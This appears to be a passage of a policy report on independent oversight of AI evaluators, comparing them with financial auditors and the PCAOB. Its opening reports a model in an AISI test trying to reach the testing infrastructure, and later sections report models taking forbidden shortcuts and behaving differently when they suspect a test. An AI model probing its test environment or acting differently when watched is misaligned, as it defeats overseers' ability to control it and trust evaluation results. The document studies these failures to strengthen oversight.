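In AI oversight, the closest thing to a bank's letter to an auditor is a record that the model can't edit. During one AISI test, a faulty setup made the task impossible, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. AISI's security systems raised an alert, which did not depend on the model's honesty or on anything it had written.

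| Evidence | Where it comes from | Main weakness | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about its own conduct | The model | It may deny or misdescribe a breach | Compare with logs |
| Written reasoning | The model | It may omit what matters | Compare with actions |
| Behaviour in tests | The model, in a setting the overseer controls | It may behave differently in real use | Vary the setting; use real tasks |
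| Internal activity | Instruments that read the model | People may misinterpret the readings | Try the instruments on planted faults |
| Server and network logs | Systems outside the model's control | The developer may withhold some | Look for known sessions |
| Confirmation by outsiders | Cloud companies and customers | They can't explain why a model acted | Ask more than one |

The evidence in the last two rows is the hardest for a model to distort, but it mostly shows what the model did. Overseers still need the weaker evidence in the rows above to judge why the model acted or what it might do next.

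### When a model suspects a test

AI models can behave much like employees who count stock more carefully in front of an auditor. Models often recognise that they are in a test, and AISI's December report includes evidence that they sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested influences its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process, in which an investigator reads the model's internal activity and a judge scores the result. The readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reported little about how these choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the tests made the models look safer or less safe than they are.

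Models can behave worse in tests than in real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed the results substantially, in a direction that depended on whether the description was correct.

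peralice's experiment fits this pattern. A single added line told Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the share of attempts in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Because the line revealed the purpose of the test, the drop doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days.

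Overseers can measure this weakness by running the same task with different descriptions of its purpose and reporting every result. An evaluator who published only the 7% would mislead readers, even though the figure is accurate. Tasks copied from real use would also help, because the model is less likely to detect that they are tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of real use alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has limits. When the results conflict, the overseer should follow the auditor's rule and keep working until it can explain why.

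### Can a norm stop a model from misleading its overseer?

Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be honest, avoid manipulating people and respect people's ability to reason for themselves. In the passage cheema quotes, it also asks them to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models that, by default, they should not mislead users through false statements or by withholding important information. It also forbids the models to steer users towards an agenda of the models' own. An evaluator who questions a model is usually just another user, so these rules should protect evaluators too.

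The norms are broader than Section 303 in some respects, because they cover ordinary conversations and persuasion that falls well short of fraud. A model that swamped an evaluator with dozens of true but one-sided claims might break no law against deceiving auditors, but it would still be steering the evaluator's judgement. The norms lack an outside enforcer like the SEC, which can take an executive to court for violating Section 303. Instead, the developer writes the norm, trains the model to follow it and usually decides whether the training has succeeded.

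Section 303 also depends on intent, which is much harder to establish for a model than for a person. AISI avoids this problem by calling an action cheating without claiming that the model meant to deceive anyone. Overseers could likewise judge breaches of a norm by what the model did. A law modelled on Section 303 would then apply to the people at the developer who knew about a breach and hid it.

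A developer's published norm is a claim that needs to be checked against other evidence, like a company's claim that its accounts are accurate. Asking the model whether it follows the norm doesn't help much, since a dishonest model would give the same answer as an honest one. But the norm gives the overseer something definite to test. In peralice's experiment, for example, Fable 5.2 fell well short of Anthropic's norm of consistent behaviour.

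## Who checks the auditors, and who would check AI overseers?

EY accepted Wirecard's screenshots despite rules on audit evidence. Such rules do little unless someone checks that auditors follow them. In the United States, the PCAOB does this for audits of listed companies. AI evaluators have no equivalent, though several proposals would create one.

### How accountants used to review one another

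Before 2002, American accountants supervised themselves through their trade body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under its peer review programme, audit firms examined one another's work every three years. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report.

Peer reviewers are cheap and know the work well. But they gain when the public trusts accountants, and a large firm that wrote a harsh report about a rival could expect a harsh one in return. Members of the panel that oversaw the peer review programme resigned together in January 2002 to protest the SEC chairman's plan for a new private body to supervise auditors. Congress created the PCAOB that July.

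### What the PCAOB can do

An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors review parts of the working papers from some of the firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky and a few chosen at random, but don't repeat the audits themselves.

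The PCAOB then publishes a report on the firm. Part I.A, which gets the most attention, covers audits in which the auditor didn't have enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. In September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released such criticisms from two earlier reports.

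The PCAOB can fine auditors and suspend or bar them from auditing listed companies. It can do the same to an audit firm that refuses to hand over documents, so its access doesn't depend on the firm's goodwill.

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers. The 2026 levy was $306.0 million, of which listed companies were to pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). An audit firm therefore can't punish the PCAOB by withholding a fee. The SEC could punish it, because the SEC approves its budget and rules, and appoints and removes its five board members. The law originally let the SEC remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

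### Do inspections make audits better?

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) studied how investors reacted to companies' earnings announcements before and after PCAOB inspections began. If investors trust reported profits more, unexpected results should move the share price more. Companies came under the new system at different times, depending on their auditor, the end of their financial year and the rollout of inspections, so the researchers could compare companies already covered with those not yet covered. Investors responded more strongly to earnings news once the system applied, and trading around annual reports also increased. This is good evidence that inspections made accounts more credible, though not necessarily more accurate.

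DeFond and Lennox (2017) came closer to measuring the audits themselves by looking at auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. When inspectors found faults in more of a firm's internal control audits, the firm later issued more adverse opinions. It did so for clients whose accounts contained errors at the time, which suggests it was catching real problems and not just protecting itself. Its fees also rose, probably because it was doing more work.

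The PCAOB's inspection results have improved sharply. In 2025, it examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The table shows the share with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Audit firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
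| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected less often | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

These figures aren't failure rates for all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. Firms also prepare for inspections. Demetrios Logothetis, who became the PCAOB's chairman in 2026 after 40 years at EY, has described how firms predict which clients inspectors might pick and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers" (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). An audit that inspectors see may therefore have been checked more than one they don't.

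### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

KPMG went further and found out which audits the inspectors had chosen. It had done badly in earlier inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. A second PCAOB employee soon joined the firm. A third, still at the PCAOB and hoping for a job at KPMG, passed on later lists. Senior people at KPMG then had staff review the listed audits and revise the working papers before the inspectors arrived.

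The scheme ended in 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm dismissed several people, including the head of its US audit practice. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million, partly because its auditors had also cheated on training exams.

This was capture of the auditors' own checker through jobs. A one-year wait before PCAOB staff could join an audit firm would have made the first employee's information stale, but it wouldn't have stopped the third from leaking lists in the hope of being hired later. The leak also made KPMG's deficiency rate a poor measure of the rest of its audits, because a lower rate would have reflected the firm's knowledge of the sample.

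An AI supervisor would have similar secrets to protect, such as which evaluations it planned to re-examine and which planted faults it would use. But if evaluators carried out only 40 major reviews a year, it could inspect all of them and would have no selection to keep secret.

### The fight over the PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. That July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC then replaced every board member except one. It also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52%. The PCAOB has approved a further reduction to $350 million for 2027,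 which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

Atkins defended the 2026 cuts as a check on the board's "considerable authority" over audit firms and on the risk of excessive burdens (CFO Brew, *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, since the board can end an auditor's career. Critics worry more about who benefits from the cuts. The PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

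The sharpest criticism is that the Big Four's inspection results have improved by an implausible amount. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, makes this argument in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The firms' deficiency rate was 8% in 2025, while the earlier trend would have put it at 14% to 17%. Kramer calculates about a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck explains the fall from the year before.

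Kramer suspects that the new board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The law lets a firm challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review it, all in private. The PCAOB dated all four of the previous year's reports on the same day, but dated the latest ones between 21 May and 22 July, with EY's last. EY's rate had also fallen furthest, and the PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had all worked at the firm. Nobody has said publicly whether they recused themselves. Kramer accepts that all this is speculation.

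The timing of the results counts against part of this theory. The acting chair reported lower preliminary deficiency rates in September 2025, about five months before the new chairman took office, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). In December, people familiar with the inspections expected EY's rate to be no higher than 9%, according to a news story reposted by Elam (2025). Inspectors reviewed 64 EY audits, so a 9% rate means at most six had deficiencies. The final number was three, down from 18 the year before. If the December account was right, later intervention could explain at most three of that 15-audit drop.

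EY credits its improved inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). Inspectors still found deficiencies in 34% of the BDO audits they reviewed and 33% of Grant Thornton's, though Kramer's complaint is about the very largest firms.

None of this rules out the possibility that inspectors were more lenient in 2025, when they worked for a body that Congress had just tried to abolish. The 1 in 14,000 figure doesn't rule it out either, because the calculation treats the audits as random draws from a similar pool each year, but inspectors choose most of them. Logothetis called the sample "non-statistical" in a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. If inspectors had picked easier audits in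 2025, the rate would have fallen without any change in the auditors' work.

An AI supervisor could avoid this argument by drawing part of its sample at random every year and publishing those results separately. It should also publish how many findings it withdrew after a challenge. The law governing the PCAOB keeps that information secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a finding was withdrawn because the challenge was well founded or as a favour.

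### Inspecting the firm before the audit

Logothetis wants inspectors to start with each firm's quality control system, meaning how it trains staff, assesses risky clients and resolves disagreements. They would then inspect individual audits to see whether the system works in practice. He compares this to aviation, where the regulator checks an airline's maintenance records and procedures instead of inspecting a few dozen planes at the gate. He also blames Andersen's failure at Enron on its quality control system. He says he doesn't intend to inspect fewer audits and may inspect more.

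Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that inspections under the plan would draw on each firm's own assessment of which clients are risky. The difficulty is that the supervisor would then depend on the firms for information, just as auditors depend on their clients. Logothetis says inspectors would challenge the firms' assessments, but they can only do so if they have seen enough audits to know when an assessment is wrong.

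The PCAOB has proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Firms had complained that parts of the new quality control standard cost more than expected. Even so, it seems odd to remove an outside check on firms' quality control systems just as inspectors plan to rely on them more.

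### Proposals for an AI supervisor

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In 2022, Raji and colleagues proposed a similar national board to oversee people who audit algorithms. Some of the bills on independent verification organisations would also give a licensing body part of this job.

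A supervisor needs public authority to demand documents and punish bad work. But the PCAOB's recent history shows that the officials who approve a supervisor's budget and appoint its board can weaken it without changing a single rule. Congress could set an AI supervisor's levy by formula for five years at a time. Protecting its board members from dismissal would be harder, given the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling. A separate, privately funded group that publishes its own analysis would be a useful safeguard. Brundage and colleagues recommend one, paid for by developers, charities, investors and insurers. Developers should probably not be the main funders, for the reasons that apply to evaluators' fees.

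Accreditation could start sooner. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialties. But an accreditor mostly sees what an evaluator can do when it applies, not how it behaves years later when a developer is pressing it for a quick answer.

The threat of losing accreditation didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, but it would deter evaluators more if accreditation gave them something valuable. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for good-faith auditing if auditors follow established best practices. A supervisor could decide whether they had, and an evaluator that hadn't would risk a lawsuit as well as its reputation.

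An AI supervisor would need to report faster than the PCAOB does, within weeks at least on serious faults. The PCAOB published the large firms' 2025 inspection reports in August 2026. By then, a developer that releases a model every two months would have released three more since the end of 2025. The supervisor would also need access to the evaluator's files from the start. Those files contain developers' secrets, so contracts between developers and evaluators would have to allow the supervisor to read them.

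Peer review would be better than nothing while there are so few evaluators, provided that reviewers redo some of the work. But each kind of risk has so few specialists that reviewers would often know who was likely to review them next, and they might go easy on those colleagues.

### Inspecting how far an evaluator leaned on AI

One of the two things a supervisor would inspect is the evaluator's conduct, including who paid it, what shares its staff own, whether anyone changed the findings after the developer complained, and how it treated staff who disagreed. The PCAOB's methods suit this well because the evidence is mostly contracts, emails and signed approvals.

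The other is how much of the judgement came from AI tools. An evaluator with no conflicts of interest could still approve a model because its staff accepted whatever results a grading system produced, and the final report wouldn't show this. An inspector can't assume that the evaluator has measured the effect of its tools, since Britain's largest audit firms hadn't.

The evaluator would have to collect the records during the work, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

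| Record | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions | Whether the tool is related to the overseen system, and whether the result can be repeated |
| Everything the tool received and returned | Whether the evaluator left out inconvenient answers |
| Staff judgements made before seeing the AI's answer | How often the AI changed their minds, and in which direction |
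| Changes that staff made to the AI's answers | Whether people corrected it or just approved it |
| Time spent on each item | Whether anyone could have read it |
| Results on planted faults | What the tool and the staff both missed |

Software can automatically log all of this except the third row. Recording a judgement first takes staff time, so the evaluator could do it for a random sample. Reviewers can easily fake time records by leaving a window open, but the records would still show if someone approved 300 transcripts in ten minutes.

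The number of corrections means little by itself. Suppose an AI tool labels 1,000 transcripts as safe or unsafe, and staff change 20 of the labels. The tool could be excellent, or the staff could have barely looked. To check, the inspector has people relabel a random 200 of the transcripts without seeing the AI's answers, and finds that 16 of the final labels are wrong. That suggests about 80 errors remain in the full set.

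*share of the AI's errors that staff caught = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + errors remaining) = 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 20%*

This assumes that all 20 changes were right and that the people relabelling are reliable. With a sample of 200, the number of remaining errors could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 125, which would mean the human review caught between roughly 14% and 29% of the errors. Even at 29%, the review would be adding little. An inspector could then order the evaluator to regrade the results before anyone relied on them.

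Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit deserves using four AI Assurance Levels, the top two of which they consider not yet feasible. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides, and at the highest it can rule out serious deception by the developer. An audit's level could be accompanied by figures showing how much the auditor depended on AI tools, such as the share of the material that only an AI examined and the share of the AI's errors that staff caught. Without such figures, an audit might claim a high level because the developer opened all its files, even though the developer's own model did most of the reading.

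### If the supervisor uses the same AI

Supervisors will want AI tools for the same reason evaluators do. Without them, a supervisor could read only a tiny part of an evaluator's files. In *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB's Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives*, Logothetis lists deploying AI among the areas where he wants outside advice.

A supervisor that uses the same model as the evaluator can still check the evaluator's honesty. It can rerun the model to see whether the published results match, whether anyone deleted bad answers, and whether the evaluator ran all the tests it claimed. Using the same model is an advantage for these checks, because a different one would give different answers even if the evaluator had done nothing wrong.

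It is far less useful for finding what the evaluator missed. In the earlier example, two tools each miss 200 of 1,000 faults. If the evaluator uses one and the supervisor uses the other, and the tools make exactly the same mistakes, the supervisor will report a perfect evaluation. If the tools' similarity is 0.5, the supervisor will report that the evaluator missed at least 8% of the faults. In both cases, the evaluator actually missed 20%.

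If evaluators and their supervisor gradually adopted the same model, the number of reported faults would fall even if evaluations weren't getting any better, which could also mislead anyone watching the trend. The PCAOB may face a version of this problem as audit firms and inspectors both buy more AI, so it would help to know whether deficiency rates fall as much where inspectors don't use AI.

An AI supervisor could build that comparison into its inspections. For each evaluation, people could recheck one random sample of results by hand, and the supervisor's AI could recheck another. If the AI found errors in 2% of its sample and people found errors in 9% of theirs, the supervisor should report the 9% and treat the gap as a measure of the errors its AI misses.

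## Which independence rules already apply to AI evaluators?

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the PCAOB, but several rules already limit who may evaluate AI systems and on what terms. A few of these rules are laws, but most are promises that developers or evaluators have made about their own conduct. Those promises barely address evaluators who rely on the system they are testing.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

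Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act copies the audit rules most closely. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must pay for an independent audit of whether it meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its recommendation algorithms create. Article 37 doesn't cover AI developers as such, and applies to a model only when it is part of one of these services.

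Under Article 37, the auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. If an audit runs from June to December 2027, the auditor must have sold no related services since June 2026 and can't sell any until December 2028. The American ban ends when the firm stops being the company's auditor, so a client could still suggest that a consulting contract will follow. Article 37 makes that harder, but it restricts only related services, so the same organisation could earn a large fee for redesigning the platform's warehouses.

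An organisation can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions, and must not unduly influence the audit. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the auditor must explain anything it could not examine.

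Article 37 leaves out the parts of the audit system that govern who chooses the auditor and who oversees the auditor's work. The platform still picks the auditor. Auditors must have proven expertise and objectivity, but no public body licenses them or inspects their work. Individual auditors also don't have to rotate, or wait before taking a job with the platform.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

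A law that New York City passed in 2021 bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. For most tools, the auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then compares the groups:

*impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group*

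If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so a low ratio does not by itself stop the employer from using the tool. The law covers only tools that largely determine the decision, such as those whose output the employer gives more weight than any other factor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

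The city's definition of independence excludes anyone who is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also excludes anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a financial interest in either, at any point during the audit. Someone who left the vendor a week before the audit could qualify if they had never worked on the tool.

Read literally, the word "using" in this definition disqualifies any auditor who has ever used the tool. That causes few problems with hiring software, which few auditors need. But if a legislator copied the definition for AI evaluators, almost none would qualify to evaluate ChatGPT or Claude. A version that covered only use during the evaluation would be more practical, and would come close to the ban on letting a system grade itself.

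### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for the most serious risks.

The promise has two exceptions. A developer can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looked for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and didn't find one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more of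 them.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically (by closing an account, for example) against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on security and user data. This promise protects evaluators from intimidation more directly than Article 37 does, although the code sets no limits on consulting, tenure or fees.

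### State laws that require outside audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. The law also covers auditor access and the retention and publication of results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, mentions no limits on the auditor's other business, tenure or fees in its account of the law.

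California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Being on the registry doesn't show that an auditor does good work.

Sources disagree on whether California's SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers counted it among the bills that failed in 2026 and described a version that would have shielded certified developers from liability. The Transparency Coalition lists it among the measures enacted that year, in a form that asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. They may be describing different versions of the bill. Either way, California has no detailed independence standard for these organisations yet, and neither the FRONTIER Act in Congress nor the pilots in other states provide one.

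### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
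2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord's oversight structure resembles corporate auditing, with its internal audit team, outside auditor and audit committee. But a listed company's audit committee also hires the auditor and sets the fee, and Mascellino mentions no such power for the AI committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He said AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also identified self-policing as one of the accord's terms. The companies later added a deadline, pledging to hire auditors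 by the end of December.

The main criticism of the accord is that it doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't establish who qualifies to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. One of Desai's examples is a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then reviews them. American rules generally prohibit financial auditors from doing the equivalent, but the accord doesn't prohibit AI evaluators from doing it.

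The objection is right, even though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business if developers had to use accredited firms. Desai also wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to face independent quality review, which the proposed "auditor of auditors" could do.

### The standard that evaluators wrote

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes its main provisions on independence. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard also includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. One question is whether anyone working on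 the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman objects that this question covers only current jobs. An evaluator could answer "no" even if they had left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract with it or received a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

These gaps have already mattered. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. METR had disclosed the talks, so the fault lies with the checklist. American accountants in that position have to tell their firm and leave the audit until the talks end.

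Ties to a competitor are another weak point. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the developer. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but not bar Goodfire from the work. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but the stake could give Goodfire a reason to be harsh towards OpenAI. American heart associations have a useful compromise for their medical guideline panels, where an expert with ties to a rival drug maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

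In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members share funders and personnel, and that much of the money comes from donors in the effective altruism movement who worry about AI catastrophes. A second opinion from another member may therefore be less independent of the first than it looks, though these ties don't make the members' findings wrong.

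### The open letter on embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and people who run evaluation organisations and so have a stake in the outcome. The letter's conditions are stricter in several places than the parts of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman criticises.

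| Subject | What the signatories want |
|---|---|
| Ownership | No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator |
| Other business | The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with frontier developers |
| Pay | No payment or other reward depends on the findings |
| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report |
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and premises as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments |
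| Publication | The evaluator has full editorial control, and the developer may redact only for limited reasons and a limited time |

The condition on other business is broader than Article 37 because it covers unrelated work and applies to every frontier developer, not just the one being examined. It would decide the Goodfire case if Anthropic's stake amounted to ownership, though a small shareholding probably wouldn't. The letter doesn't define "significant", so it's unclear whether the term would cover a consulting firm that earns 2% of its revenue from a developer.

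The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the developer's board, so that they could bypass the executives in charge of a release. They don't propose a limit on how long an evaluator may work with the same developer. The letter is not binding, and the signatories want someone to codify and enforce conditions like these.

### How outsiders now work inside developers

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Six days later, the day the open letter came out, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).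 That averages at least $200 million a year each, well above the £66 million budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so whether it meets the letter's condition would depend on how much other business it does with Anthropic and its rivals.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet six employees of the evaluator METR now have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Developers have good security reasons for keeping unreleased models on their own machines, but an evaluator who uses a developer's workspace and equipment depends on that developer operationally.

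METR has fewer financial ties to AI companies than most evaluators do. It runs on donations and takes no money from AI companies or from frontier developers' employees. Developers do give it free use of their models, which METR describes as "significant free tokens", and it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. The free use for engineering is closer to a gift than to the access METR needs to evaluate models, and it can also make METR depend on the developers' tools.

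Critics doubt that people can stay impartial under these conditions. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to Friday drinks and become friends with the people they audit. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because even a million files can be useless.

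Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. Those rules might not require the whole organisation to do so, because an audit firm can often solve such a problem by reassigning the person concerned. But the comparison is fair for individuals. In 2016 the SEC penalised EY over auditors who had grown too close to clients' executives, including one auditor who was in a romantic relationship with an executive.

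An embedded evaluator who works through an employee's account might also see more cautious behavior from the model than customers do. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to be more cautious with AI lab employees. Evaluators could check for this by running the same tests from an ordinary customer account.

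### What the first embedded assessment produced

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. METR's first results, published on 5 November, provide mixed evidence on this.

METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important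 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR also published a finding that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. This is some evidence that METR could disagree in public, but one review can't show how METR would behave if a finding threatened to delay a valuable release, or whether Anthropic would then invite it back.

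Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence private and publish little more than an opinion. Readers can rely on that opinion partly because PCAOB inspectors can read the working papers. No outside inspector can demand METR's working papers, so readers have to trust METR about evidence that Anthropic chose to remove. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. A government institute or other neutral reader could check whether Anthropic is following that rule if it had access to the full version.

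### What developers want from outside assessments

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" as an addition to internal work. It says outsiders can confirm a developer's own tests, examine a model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Developers may combine these uses, but to avoid self-review they should hire different organisations to design their internal tests and to confirm the results.

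The sharpest disagreement with the open letter is about access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and wants training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) protected. Its concern is legitimate, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards. But an evaluator often can't tell what information is necessary before seeing it, and under this approach the developer decides. The letter's signatories would by default let evaluators see what senior staff can see, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

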